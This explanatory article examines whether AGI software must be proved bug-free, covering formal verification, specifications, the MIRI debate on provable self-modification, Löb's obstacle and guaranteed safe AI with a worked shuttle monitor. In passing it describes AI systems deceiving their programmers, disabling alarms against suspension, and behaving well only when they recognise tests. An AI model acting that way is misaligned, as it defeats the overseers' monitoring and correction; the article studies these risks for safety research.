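# Does AGI Code Have to Be Bug-Free? Proof, Testing and Tolerable Flaws in Safety-Critical AI

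## What do "bug-free", "proved" and "safe" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Some researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping such systems from causing harm, have argued that nobody should run an AGI until its code is free of bugs or a mathematical proof covers it. Engineers who use computers to control aircraft, reactors and railway signals have faced a similar question for decades, and they generally require more evidence for software whose failure would be worse. The dispute over AGI is partly about danger and partly about words, because "bug-free", "proved" and "safe" mean different things.

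### Bugs, failures and specifications

A bug, or fault, is a defect in a system's code, design or requirements that can make the system misbehave. A failure is an occasion on which the system does the wrong thing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines an error as a wrong internal state, such as a wrong number in memory, that may lead to a failure. A fault stays dormant, causing no error, until some input or circumstance activates it. Even then, the program may overwrite the wrong number before anything uses it, and no failure follows.

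A software fault causes a failure every time the triggering circumstances arise, as John Rushby points out in *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009). The only uncertainty is how often those circumstances will arise, so engineers can quote a failure rate for a program even though it contains nothing random and does not wear out as a pump does.

Behaviour is wrong only relative to a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, by Stephen Wolfram, illustrates this with Turing machines, very simple abstract computers that follow a handful of rules. One of them adds 1 correctly to every number up to 62, but given 63 it returns 72. The machine followed its own rules exactly, so this is a bug only if it was supposed to do something else, such as add 1.

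Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. Wolfram's machine would have passed if testing had stopped at 62. Real software has far more cases to try. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, cites in Communications of the ACM an estimate of 10⁴⁰ possible states for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Formal verification replaces the sample with a machine-checked mathematical proof that the system, as modelled, meets its specification for every allowed input. Wolfram also produced such proofs for machines that do add 1 to every number.

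The usual tool is a proof assistant, a program such as Lean or Rocq that checks every step of a formal proof. A person or, increasingly, an AI may write the proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes how an AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved that, at every compression level, the translated version can compress and then decompress any file smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) and return the original. No test suite could try all those files. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so it would also hold for two programs that only copied the file.

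A proof assistant cannot check that a specification describes the right thing, which is a separate job called validation. Lean's reference manual states that the program can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people intended. Mathematicians also keep the two jobs apart. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The Lean community then certified both the statement and the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts can vet the statement of a famous conjecture with some confidence, but software specifications are harder to vet. The standard for the C programming language, written in English, runs to hundreds of pages and still draws reports of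 gaps and mistakes after 35 years, according to Diminished Capacity's *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3*.

### A proved program that pays the wrong person

Suppose a customer uses a bank's withdrawal function to request an amount *a* from an account with balance *b*. If *a* is positive and no larger than *b*, the function subtracts *a* from the balance and sends *a* to the payee. Otherwise it refuses and changes nothing. The bank's engineers write one specification, which is that a call must never make a non-negative balance negative.

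The proof has two cases. If the function refuses, the balance is still *b*, which was not negative. If it pays, the new balance is *b* − *a*, and because *a* ≤ *b* this is zero or more. So the function cannot make the balance negative for any account or any amount, including amounts nobody will ever request.

Suppose, though, that the line that sends the money picks up the previous customer's account number. The proof still holds, because the payee isn't part of the theorem. The function never overdraws an account, but it pays the wrong person every time. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that verified seL4, the small core of an operating system, warns in *The Proof* that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

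A fuller specification fixes this by requiring that, for every valid request, the payer's balance falls by *a*, the payee's rises by *a*, and no other account changes. A proof that the code meets this specification rules out the misdirected payment, but it doesn't show that the person at the machine owns the account. The proof may also assume that withdrawals happen one at a time. If two requests for 80 arrive together, and both check a balance of 100 before either subtracts, the account ends at −60. The proof is still sound, but it doesn't cover this case because the bank's computers broke its assumption.

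Rushby calls software "correct" if it meets its requirements and "perfect" if it will never fail however long it runs, so its requirements must also be right. The first withdrawal function is correct but imperfect. People who ask for bug-free AGI code presumably want perfection, since a correct program can still fail if its specification is bad. Leveson holds that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than coding errors.

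### What a proof rests on

Software correctness involves four layers: the property people care about (for instance, that customers receive their own money), the specification, the implementation (the code), and the reality in which the code runs, including its chips, networks and customers. Validation checks that the specification captures the property, and formal verification proves that the implementation meets the specification. The link from code to reality rests on assumptions that engineers can test and inspect but cannot prove outright.

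"Verified" can mean very different things. June Andronick's *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean* sorts claims by how strong the proved property is and how far the thing being verified is from the real machine. Never dividing by zero is a weak property. A proof that the binary code the processor executes fully agrees with a detailed specification establishes a strong property close to the machine.

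A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it appears to mean. The proof of the seL4 kernel is among the most thorough for any working software, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists its assumptions. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM chips) are correct, and it leaves out about 1,200 lines that start the system up. It also assumes that the hardware behaves as modelled and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof that secrets do not leak excludes leaks through timing.

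The developers reasonably regard this list as a strength, because a reviewer can concentrate on a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines. They also accept that the proof will always rest on some assumptions about the physical world. For example, the theorem no longer applies if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

Rushby ranks errors in turning the requirements into formal statements first among the hazards, then gaps in what the proof covers. He ranks bugs in the proof checker itself last, though newcomers tend to worry about them most. As of 2009, he knew of no false result that had got past a major verification system and into wider use. Developers reduce the risk by keeping the kernel, the part of the checker that matters, very small. The kernel of the proof assistant HOL Light is about 400 lines. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in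 several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

AI-written proofs make the checker matter more. The Lean manual groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, and recommends checking them in an isolated environment against several independent kernels. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that running the proved program also adds the compiler and the supporting code that Lean programs need at run time to the trusted base.

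### Bugs that do no harm

A program can also have a real bug that hurts nobody, the reverse of the withdrawal function. An example is the usual program for binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle and discarding the half that cannot contain it. To find the middle, the program adds the lowest and highest positions still being searched and divides by two. Java stores those positions as whole numbers no larger than 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If the sum exceeds this limit, it wraps round to a negative number, and the program looks for an entry at a negative position and stops with an error.

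This takes a list of roughly a billion entries. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the version in Java's standard library, reports in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that the bug was there for about nine years before it broke somebody's program. The same bug was in a well-known textbook, in a program that its author, Jon Bentley, had both proved correct and tested. Bentley had reasoned that the line computes an average, which is true for ordinary whole numbers but not always for the numbers a computer stores.

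The bug in the search cannot affect a clinic with a list of 10,000 patients, because the largest sum the program can compute is 19,998. A careful reviewer would still report the bug, even though it cannot cause a failure unless the list grows about a hundred-thousandfold. Similarly, chip makers find design faults in processors after production has begun, and they keep publishing lists of these faults for as long as the chips are in use.

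Whether the bug matters therefore depends on where the program runs, as does safety in general. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Leveson argues in Communications of the ACM that software cannot be unsafe on its own, because it only releases bits, and harm comes from whatever the bits control. She compares it to a gun that fires perfectly every time, first in an empty desert and then in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places but much less safe in the mall.

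The four combinations look like this, with "bug" meaning a departure of the code from its specification:

| | Safe where it runs | Unsafe where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| **No bug in the code** | A withdrawal function that meets the fuller specification, at a bank that checks identity and handles one request at a time | The function that never overdraws an account and pays the wrong person |
| **Bug in the code** | The faulty binary search on a clinic's list of 10,000 patients | The same search in a control system whose list passes a billion entries and whose crash endangers people |

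### Which parts of an AI system could be bug-free?

The term "bug-free" could apply to three parts of a current AI system. One is the training code, which is ordinary software that runs data through a neural network and adjusts the network's numbers to improve a score. It can have ordinary bugs, including ones that cause no error message. For example, if the code that grades the model's answers mistakenly rewards some wrong ones, the training run will still finish normally, and the damage will show up only in how the model behaves.

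The scaffold is the ordinary code around the trained model: the servers that run it, the tools it can use, the permissions that limit those tools, and the monitoring. "Bug" has its everyday meaning in this code, and engineers can often write the specification. For example, "The model cannot change any file outside this folder" is already almost precise enough to state as a theorem.

The weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network does, are different. A large model has billions of them or more, all set by training, so no programmer chose any of them for a purpose, and no document gives the right value for any one of them. There is a specification of sorts at the lowest level, which is to multiply and add these numbers in a given order. A server can follow it without error while the model recommends a lethal dose of a medicine. By that specification the network has made no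 error, just as Wolfram's machine had made none.

Developers describe in ordinary language how they want a model to behave, and a reply that breaks those rules is a failure. The word "bug" fits such a failure poorly, because it suggests a small, local defect in something with a known correct form. There is no faulty line of code to find, and the rules use words like "harmful", which nobody has defined precisely enough for a proof assistant. The usual remedy is more training, which adjusts many weights at once and may disturb behaviour that was fine before. Even if the training code and scaffold were perfect, the model could still break the rules.

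### Two standards for running a system

Under the stricter standard, nobody runs the system until it is free of bugs or a proof covers the properties that matter. People often confuse these two demands. Freedom from bugs is a fact about the system that could hold without anyone knowing, while a proof is evidence and depends on a trusted base. Since nobody can directly observe that a system is bug-free, the stricter standard in practice requires proof, although some assessors estimate the probability that a system is bug-free.

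The other standard allows people to run a flawed system if they have good evidence that its flaws are tolerable. Avižienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it can avoid failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". In its vocabulary for electrical storage systems, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and leaves people to decide case by case which risks are tolerable.

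Each standard is hard to apply. Supporters of proof have to write the specification, which nobody has done for the weights of a large model. Supporters of tolerable flaws need a believable estimate of how often and how badly the system will fail, and then someone has to accept that estimate on behalf of everyone a failure could affect.

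## Why did some researchers say that AGI needs proof?

The stricter standard comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. He was thinking about an AI that rewrites its own code. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for what would follow, as the machines found further improvements and soon left human intelligence far behind.

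If an AI can rewrite itself, a bug in the part that evaluates changes could alter the AI's goals, and the altered AI would then evaluate the next change. Ordinary software doesn't have this problem, because a bug stays as it is until somebody fixes it. Yudkowsky used the name Friendly AI for a system whose goals are good for people and stay good as it rewrites itself. The argument for proof is mainly about keeping the goals good during that process.

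### What the researchers asked for

In September 2005 Yudkowsky explained on a mailing list why proof appealed to him. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in 2013, reprinted the remark in the institute's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. Yudkowsky argued that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, since there are "no independent sources of failure". He did not claim that proof brings certainty, because the axioms might contradict one another without anyone knowing. Informal arguments, however, become less reliable as they get longer. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, an argument of ten steps is about 99% reliable and one of ten thousand is almost worthless.

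Yudkowsky (2006) used the example of computer chips in a draft book chapter. Nobody can predict what an arbitrary program will do, he wrote, but engineers can build chips that multiply correctly because they choose designs they understand. A chip with 155 million transistors is worth proving correct, since the maker cannot patch it after sale. People would miss errors in a proof of ten billion steps, and the theorem-proving programs of the time could not find such a proof unaided. So engineers chose the intermediate results, and software filled in and checked the steps between them. An AI that could do both could verify changes to its own code in the same way. Yudkowsky called this "one way" such an AI might keep its goals knowably stable.

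By December 2008 he was less tentative. In a blog post he described programmers who understand intelligence well enough to build a mind whose changes to itself are "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic", and said he could see no other way to aim precisely enough. In the final version of the chapter, published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he dismissed the leading methods of the day on similar grounds. He called neural networks opaque, and said that evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, produced code that usually did what the programmer asked under the tested circumstances but might also do something else.

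None of these passages includes a requirement for bug-free code. "Provably noncatastrophic" is a far weaker condition, and an AI could meet it and still crash often. Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, which would raise confidence in its goals, rather than proofs about what it would do in the physical world. He reported that the institute's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because people so often took it as a promise of perfect safety. He at first found no example of Yudkowsky using the phrase, but in October 2014 he added the 2008 passages and the 2005 remark to the article after a reader sent them to him.

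One programmer in the surrounding discussion did literally argue that people must learn to write bug-free code before they build an AGI, reasoning that nearly every way an AGI could go wrong could be treated as a subtle kind of bug. Critics tended to attribute a similar view to Yudkowsky, who complained that they were attacking strawmen.

Muehlhauser's article is mostly a warning against trusting proofs too much, with examples from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could invert his encryption system only by factoring a very large number. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could succeed much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message, which the theorem did not cover. In 2007 another team published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof. Two years later other researchers easily broke the scheme because the proof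 contained an error. Muehlhauser concluded that nobody can be completely sure of a formal definition of friendliness or of the reasoning built on it, and he expected friendliness to be harder to define than security.

Yet according to the same article, the institute's message is that an AGI might work if we prove it correct, but "definitely won't work" if we don't. The cryptographic cases support the first claim well. Muehlhauser gives no argument there for the second, and he softens it in a footnote, suggesting that only the top control layer of an early AGI might need to be open to proof. The reason for "definitely" is a calculation that Yudkowsky had made elsewhere.

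### How small risks add up

Suppose an AI makes *n* changes to itself on the way to becoming highly capable, and each change has a small chance *p* of corrupting its goals, given that the earlier changes did not. Suppose also that an AI with corrupted goals does not restore the old ones, because it judges later changes by the new ones. The chance that the original goals survive is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

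When *p* is one in a million, a thousand changes are almost harmless, but the chance of survival falls to about 37% after a million changes and to practically zero after a billion. Yudkowsky's chapter applies the same reasoning to people. Even if nobody aged and everyone kept the death rate of a 15-year-old, an accident would eventually kill each of them.

Proof replaces many separate risks with one shared risk. Suppose the AI accepts a change only with a proof that its goals survive, and every such proof relies on the same assumption, for instance that the axioms are sound and the definition of "goals survive" is right. All the changes are safe if that assumption is true, so a 1% chance that it is false makes the total risk 1%, however many changes the AI makes.

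| Number of changes | Risk when each change separately has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the goals | Risk when every change relies on one assumption with a 1% chance of being false |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 1% |
| 1,000,000,000 | as good as 100% | 1% |

On these numbers, skipping proof is safer for fewer than about 10,000 changes, but proof is far safer over long chains of changes. Without proof, keeping the total risk over a billion changes to 1% would require a risk of about one in a hundred billion per change.

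The shared 1% needs scrutiny too. The essayist Gwern points out that proofs are unreliable in practice, as the broken signature scheme illustrates. Machine checking catches most errors of that kind, but it doesn't catch a wrong definition. Yudkowsky's own chapter describes an AI that learns to value human happiness from pictures of smiling faces and, once it is powerful enough, fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Even with a flawless proof that every rewrite preserves its goals, this AI would keep the mistaken goal.

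Some risks also recur independently with each rewrite, even with proofs, such as a stray particle flipping a bit. Yudkowsky argued that a computer chip is highly deterministic compared with the outside world, so one could hope to reduce these risks to almost nothing there. That seems fair for changes to code, since hardware can detect and correct most flipped bits. The argument is weaker for changes whose safety depends on facts about the world.

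### Why an AI has trouble trusting its successor

To prove its own changes safe, an AI has to reason about a successor that will do the same. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. LessWrong's *tiling agents* defines an agent that "tiles" as one that can build similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then build further versions in a repeating pattern.

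An AI that acts only when its proof system shows the action to be safe might design a faster successor that follows the same rule. A human engineer would approve the design, because the successor acts only on proofs of safety and whatever the system proves is true. The AI cannot use the same argument, because it cannot prove that whatever its own system proves is true. According to Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a consistent proof system of the usual kind can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. So the AI would have to check each of the successor's possible actions in advance, but the successor was meant to think of actions its builder could not.

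The AI could use a stronger proof system that can prove its successor's weaker one sound. But each successor would then need a weaker system than the last, and after enough generations the system could not be weakened any further. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this loss of strength in simplified settings. They described the underlying puzzle as only partly solved, and their extension to uncertain environments as very crude.

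Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on machine learning, doubted that the obstacle mattered in practice. He argued that engineers who verify real programs don't run into it because they choose designs that are easy to check, and that an AI could do the same. It could sort the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups, list every move between groups that a new program might cause, and have a computer check the list. Benja Fallenstein, who worked on the problem with the institute, replied that this works for the next program but not for the millionth. People today can't reason in detail about a design that a much smarter machine will base on principles they don't understand. They can only reason that the millionth AI is safe because its builder builds only safe AIs, as did the builder before that, and Löb's theorem obstructs this form of argument.

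Fallenstein seems right about open-ended chains of successors. When asked for a concrete case, though, Fallenstein could offer toy models but no realistic AGI that ran into the obstacle, because nobody could write down a realistic AGI. Work on tiling has continued since, and LessWrong lists posts on it up to November 2024, when the researcher Abram Demski was seeking collaborators. One person asked Demski whether people could avoid the extra difficulty by permanently fixing the outer learning procedure and letting only what it learns become powerful.

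### The 2012 exchange over "heuristic safety"

Joshua Fox, who wrote on safety engineering for AGI, raised a more practical objection in 2012. People might well build AGI from heuristics, methods that usually work but that nobody can prove correct, before any theory of Friendly AI was ready. It would then be useful to have stopgap safety measures, even fallible ones, and to develop them alongside the theory.

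Others reasoned that although each safeguard might fail, an AI would have to get past all of them. If three safeguards each fail one time in five, and do so independently, all three will fail together less than one time in a hundred. Several people doubted that safeguards would fail independently against an AI smarter than its designers, since it might find a single weakness that defeats them all.

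Yudkowsky answered that he was not asking for perfect safety. He had looked for a way to keep the chance of failure below 1 and found none that avoided the strict methods. He argued that any independent risk per modification would add up to near-certain disaster over a billion modifications, so a plan that felt 40% likely to work was almost sure to fail. He said people content with 40% would not notice this because they never think the problem through in enough detail to see the design's flaws. He advised them to isolate a subproblem, solve it, and know that they had solved it.

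He did allow for monitoring. Programmers could look for signs that an AI was, for example, starting to search for ways to deceive them. He thought they should abandon the whole approach if they saw such a sign, and he called it suicidal to correct the AI and carry on. He also thought any such alarm would be hard to keep working, since an AI that rewrites itself would keep the alarm only if its goals made it prefer to be suspended and examined when the alarm went off.

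His point about standards is a good one for research, and a cryptography research assistant supported it in the same discussion. The assistant said that no professional in cryptography hopes for perfect security either, and that a theorem from a major journal had turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. But a good habit for researchers is different from a condition for running a system. Going from "40% is a sloppy estimate" to "the real chance is about zero" depends on assuming a billion independent risks, and critics disputed that assumption on several grounds.

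### Do the errors have to compound?

The formula (1 − *p*)ⁿ assumes that *p* stays the same. If a more capable AI also checks its changes better, *p* might fall with each one. If the first change has a 1% risk, the second 0.5%, the third 0.25% and so on, the total risk is at most 2%, even if the changes never stop. The risks needn't be tiny, so long as they shrink fast enough. Another commentator added that a flaw the designers missed might be found and fixed by the fourth or tenth generation.

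Supporters of the original argument asked why the risk should shrink. They argued that if the bug is in the part of the AI that decides what counts as a bug, more intelligence will not remove it and might introduce others. One supporter noted that an AI could learn exactly what its makers had intended and be no more influenced by it than by learning the mass of the Moon. This reply is strong for flaws in an AI's goals but weak for ordinary defects such as slow or crashing code, which an AI with almost any goal would have reason to repair.

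If the risk halves with each change, the first seven changes account for 99% of the total risk. People are best placed to inspect those changes because the AI is at its least capable then. It is therefore reasonable to hope that the risk will shrink if people handle the early changes carefully and the AI ends up wanting to be as careful as they were. Whether the AI would want this is in doubt.

Steinhardt questioned the premise that only logic can stop errors from piling up, and suggested using a tool from probability theory called a supermartingale. Fallenstein worked out what this might mean for an AI with a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 is a catastrophe from which it can never recover. Suppose the AI makes a change only if its expected score afterwards is at least as high as its score now. If it starts at 0.99, its expected score at any later time is at least 0.99. Since the score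 cannot exceed 1, the chance that it is still above 0 must also be at least 99%, however many changes the AI makes.

The rule works without proof that any single change is safe, because it limits how much risk the AI may take. At a score of 0.99, the AI may take a 1% chance of catastrophe only if success would raise the score to 1. Once the score reaches 1, it may take no risk at all.

Fallenstein thought this restated the problem, since nobody knew what the score would measure. Yudkowsky asked where the probabilities would come from. Statistical testing gives reliable figures only while new cases resemble the tested ones, and an AI that keeps growing more capable keeps changing its circumstances. Steinhardt granted that the idea might be a rephrasing but defended it as useful, because it suggests a policy of taking a risk only when the AI expects to learn enough from it to reduce later risks.

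Paul Christiano, another researcher who had worked on logic with the institute, took a middle position. He would have been somewhat surprised if an AI often proved interesting statements in its normal thinking, but he thought logic could still matter as the most expressive language available for making exact claims about thought.

To locate the disagreement, Fallenstein proposed a thought experiment. Suppose engineers made a working digital copy of Steinhardt's brain, and the copy tried to become superintelligent through billions of small changes, using careful human judgement to approve each one. Fallenstein expected the copy either to end up with different values or to stop early because it realised it could not be confident enough. Anyone who believes the copy would succeed with its values intact has little reason to insist on proof. Yudkowsky allowed in these discussions that the eventual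 solution might not use theorems and might only share their useful property, that the risk does not grow with the length of the chain.

### How fast would the changes come?

All this matters only if an AI makes a great many changes before anyone can step in. Yudkowsky thought it might, and his chapter compares self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each splitting atom released neutrons that could split others. If each split caused slightly fewer than one further split on average, the reaction died away, and if it caused slightly more than one, the reaction grew by itself. Likewise, an AI whose improvements each led to 1.0006 further improvements would behave very differently from one at 0.9994, and it would improve at the speed of electronics instead of the speed of research.

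Fox had conceded in his original post that imperfect safeguards would be useless if an AGI improved itself explosively, but he disputed whether the explosion would follow soon after the first AGI. If it came slowly, people might keep imperfect systems in check for years while others finished the theory.

Suppose an AI goes through 20 generations and each has a 1% chance of acquiring bad goals. The total risk is about 18%. If people examine every generation before it builds the next, and catch nine out of ten corruptions in time, the total falls to about 2%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that with few generations and honest inspection, better inspection can provide much of the safety that Yudkowsky wanted from proof. It can't do so if an AI makes a billion changes overnight, because people would have no chance to inspect them.

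### From written AI to trained AI

Yudkowsky's chapter described a "nightmare scenario" in which the field developed powerful, mature techniques that could produce an AI but not a Friendly one, so anyone who wanted a Friendly AI would have to redo thirty years of work. In August 2013, Muehlhauser still saw a chance to avoid this. In MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, he observed that programs built from explicit logical statements can be checked by formal proof, while a neural network's behaviour is spread across its weights. He suggested investing more in transparent methods, though he wondered whether logical systems would remain more transparent as they grew. He thought a system of 200 logical rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a web of linked probabilities) with 200 nodes. He was less sure about 100,000 of each, because people can at least query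 the network for its probabilities.

Developers instead train the most capable systems as large neural networks. The goals of such a system, if it has any, are not written in a section of code that researchers could prove stays the same after a rewrite. Proving that a new version has the same goals as the old one was a hard problem for the AI of 2008, but those goals would have been something its programmers wrote. For a trained network, researchers would first have to define what "the same goals" means. Under newer proposals called guaranteed safe AI, researchers would instead try to prove things about a system's effects on a model of the world.

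Training also complicates the arithmetic. Steinhardt had remarked that learning is already a kind of self-modification, and a training run changes a network's weights over and over. But a program that the network does not control decides each change using a score. As long as the score is right, later changes can undo a bad one, so errors do not build up as they would if each version of the network approved the next.

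Models have meanwhile begun to help build their successors. They write much of the code at the companies that train them, and they design and run experiments on the next model. This is closer to what Good and Yudkowsky had in mind than anything that existed in 2013, but it does not yet look like a billion quick rewrites. There are few generations of models, and each differs from the last by an entire training run. Nobody can show that the chance of such a run corrupting the model's goals is as low as one in a million. AI agents make far more edits to training code, test suites and monitoring software, and because this is ordinary code, proof is at least possible. One bad edit to the program that scores the next model's answers could shape the goals of every later model that learns from those scores.

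## What would have to be proved about a modern AI system, and can it be?

Nobody can yet write down a trained network's goals, so people who still want proof now mostly propose proving claims about an AI system's effects on the world or the limits that the machines around it enforce. Such proofs could be possible even if the system's goals stay unknown.

### Making the AI supply the proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes asking an AI to write a program together with a proof that the program meets a specification, and running the program only if a proof checker accepts the proof. This could work because proofs are often hard to find but easy to check. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, needs only about 300 lines of code. A sound checker never accepts a proof of something false, however clever the AI that wrote it, so people could use this method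 even with an AI that was trying to deceive them.

Proof-carrying code is a program that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. George Necula proposed it in his 1998 thesis for fairly simple guarantees, and Tegmark and Omohundro would extend it to physical machines. Processors would run only proof-carrying code. If a terrorist group used an AGI to design a virus, the design software, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones for spreading it would not work without proofs of safety. People would write the specifications, with help from AI.

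Tegmark and Omohundro also predict, in a claim they call controversial, that the finished systems will mostly not be neural networks. Networks would discover how to do things, and AI would then turn those discoveries into ordinary code with proofs attached. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, doubts that this would be competitive. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he expects that explicit software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so somebody will still have to deal with the risks of neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro note that trained translation systems and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code. Their plan therefore depends on extracting that skill from the weights in a readable form, which nobody has done for a whole language model.

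### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The following year Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, grouped several such proposals under the name guaranteed safe AI. The 17 authors included Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe system has a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which sets out the effects that people will accept. It also has a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

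Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a design of this kind for a self-driving car. A much simpler vehicle is enough to show how the parts fit together. Suppose a neural network drives a shuttle along a straight road. The world model has four assumptions:

- The shuttle gains at most 2 metres per second of speed each second.
- Its brakes take off at least 5 metres per second of speed each second.
- Any obstacle ahead stands still.
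- The sensor reports the distance to the obstacle correctly.

The specification is that the shuttle never hits the obstacle. To enforce it, engineers add a small program, called a monitor, that checks the speed and distance ten times a second and can take over and brake.

At 10 metres per second the shuttle needs 10 metres to stop. At worst, the network could accelerate as hard as possible until the next check, carrying the shuttle 1.01 metres forward and bringing it to 10.2 metres per second. It would then need 10.41 metres to stop. So the monitor leaves the network in control only if the gap is at least 11.42 metres, and otherwise it brakes. The monitor does the same calculation for every other speed.

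The proof goes from one check to the next. Suppose the gap is at least the stopping distance at one check. If the monitor leaves the network in control, the gap will still be at least the stopping distance at the next check, because the monitor has already allowed for the worst the network could do. If the monitor brakes, every metre the shuttle travels shortens its stopping distance by at least a metre, so there is still enough room. A shuttle that starts with enough room to stop therefore always has enough room. The proof holds whatever the network's size, and even if its commands were chosen to cause a collision.

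On ice, the brakes might slow the shuttle by only 1 metre per second each second, and it would then need 50 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If the monitor brakes with 11.4 metres left, the shuttle hits the obstacle at nearly 9 metres per second. The proof is still valid, but its world model doesn't describe that road. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover everything relevant to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. Engineers could assume ice at all times, but then a shuttle travelling at 10 metres per second would need about 53 metres of clear road even in dry weather.

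People are harder to model than ice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the things a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. But if the list includes stepping out from behind a parked van three metres ahead, the shuttle can satisfy the specification only by creeping past every parked van. The engineers have to choose between a slow shuttle, a weaker specification and a guarantee that holds only with some probability.

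A specification is sometimes easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can formally define recognising a pedestrian in an image, but a collision is easy to define. For a chatbot, even the whole-system specification is hard to write, because whether advice harms someone depends on facts about that person and on what they do next. An AI that searches hard for ways to satisfy a rough substitute for "harmless" may also find cases where the substitute is wrong.

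### Guarantees that fall short of certainty

Guaranteed safe AI doesn't always require a proof that nothing can go wrong. The definition also allows an upper limit on the probability that the system breaks its specification, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts on a scale.

| | Bottom of the scale | Part of the way up | Top of the scale |
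|---|---|---|---|
| **World model (0 to 5)** | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | No model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| **Specification (0 to 7)** | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to state | Everything people might want, in every context |
| **Verifier (0 to 10)** | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that make the system fail | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

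They think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above, which means at least calculating how much the tests have left uncovered. They consider ordinary testing insufficient because it relies on the system meeting the same kinds of situations in use as in the tests. An AI that could recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

A proof of safety in a world model can also be combined with a limit on how likely the model is to be wrong. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and engineers have proved the system safe in the model for *n* steps. Then the probability that the system is safe in reality is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The shuttle's monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of a safe hour's driving is only about 96.5%, because small risks add up over many steps, as they do over a long chain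 of self-modifications. To guarantee an hourly risk below one in a million, ε would have to be below about three in a hundred billion.

This calculation is pessimistic if errors come in runs, as they would on an icy morning that invalidates thousands of checks in a row. Even so, ε has to be estimated from evidence about roads, brakes and weather, not from the proof.

### What researchers can prove about networks themselves

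The shuttle proof works by avoiding the network. Other researchers try to prove properties of networks directly, and since 2020 they have held a yearly competition for the tools that do it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools.

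Many of the tools start with a range for each input and work out, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit of the network could produce. If even the worst possible output is acceptable, the property holds for every input in the starting range. But ranges lose information. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but a tool that tracks only ranges gives an answer between −1 and 1. It can narrow that range by splitting the problem into cases, such as *x* below a half and *x* above a half, and handling each separately. In a deep network, the ranges get looser with every layer, and the number of cases can grow enormously.

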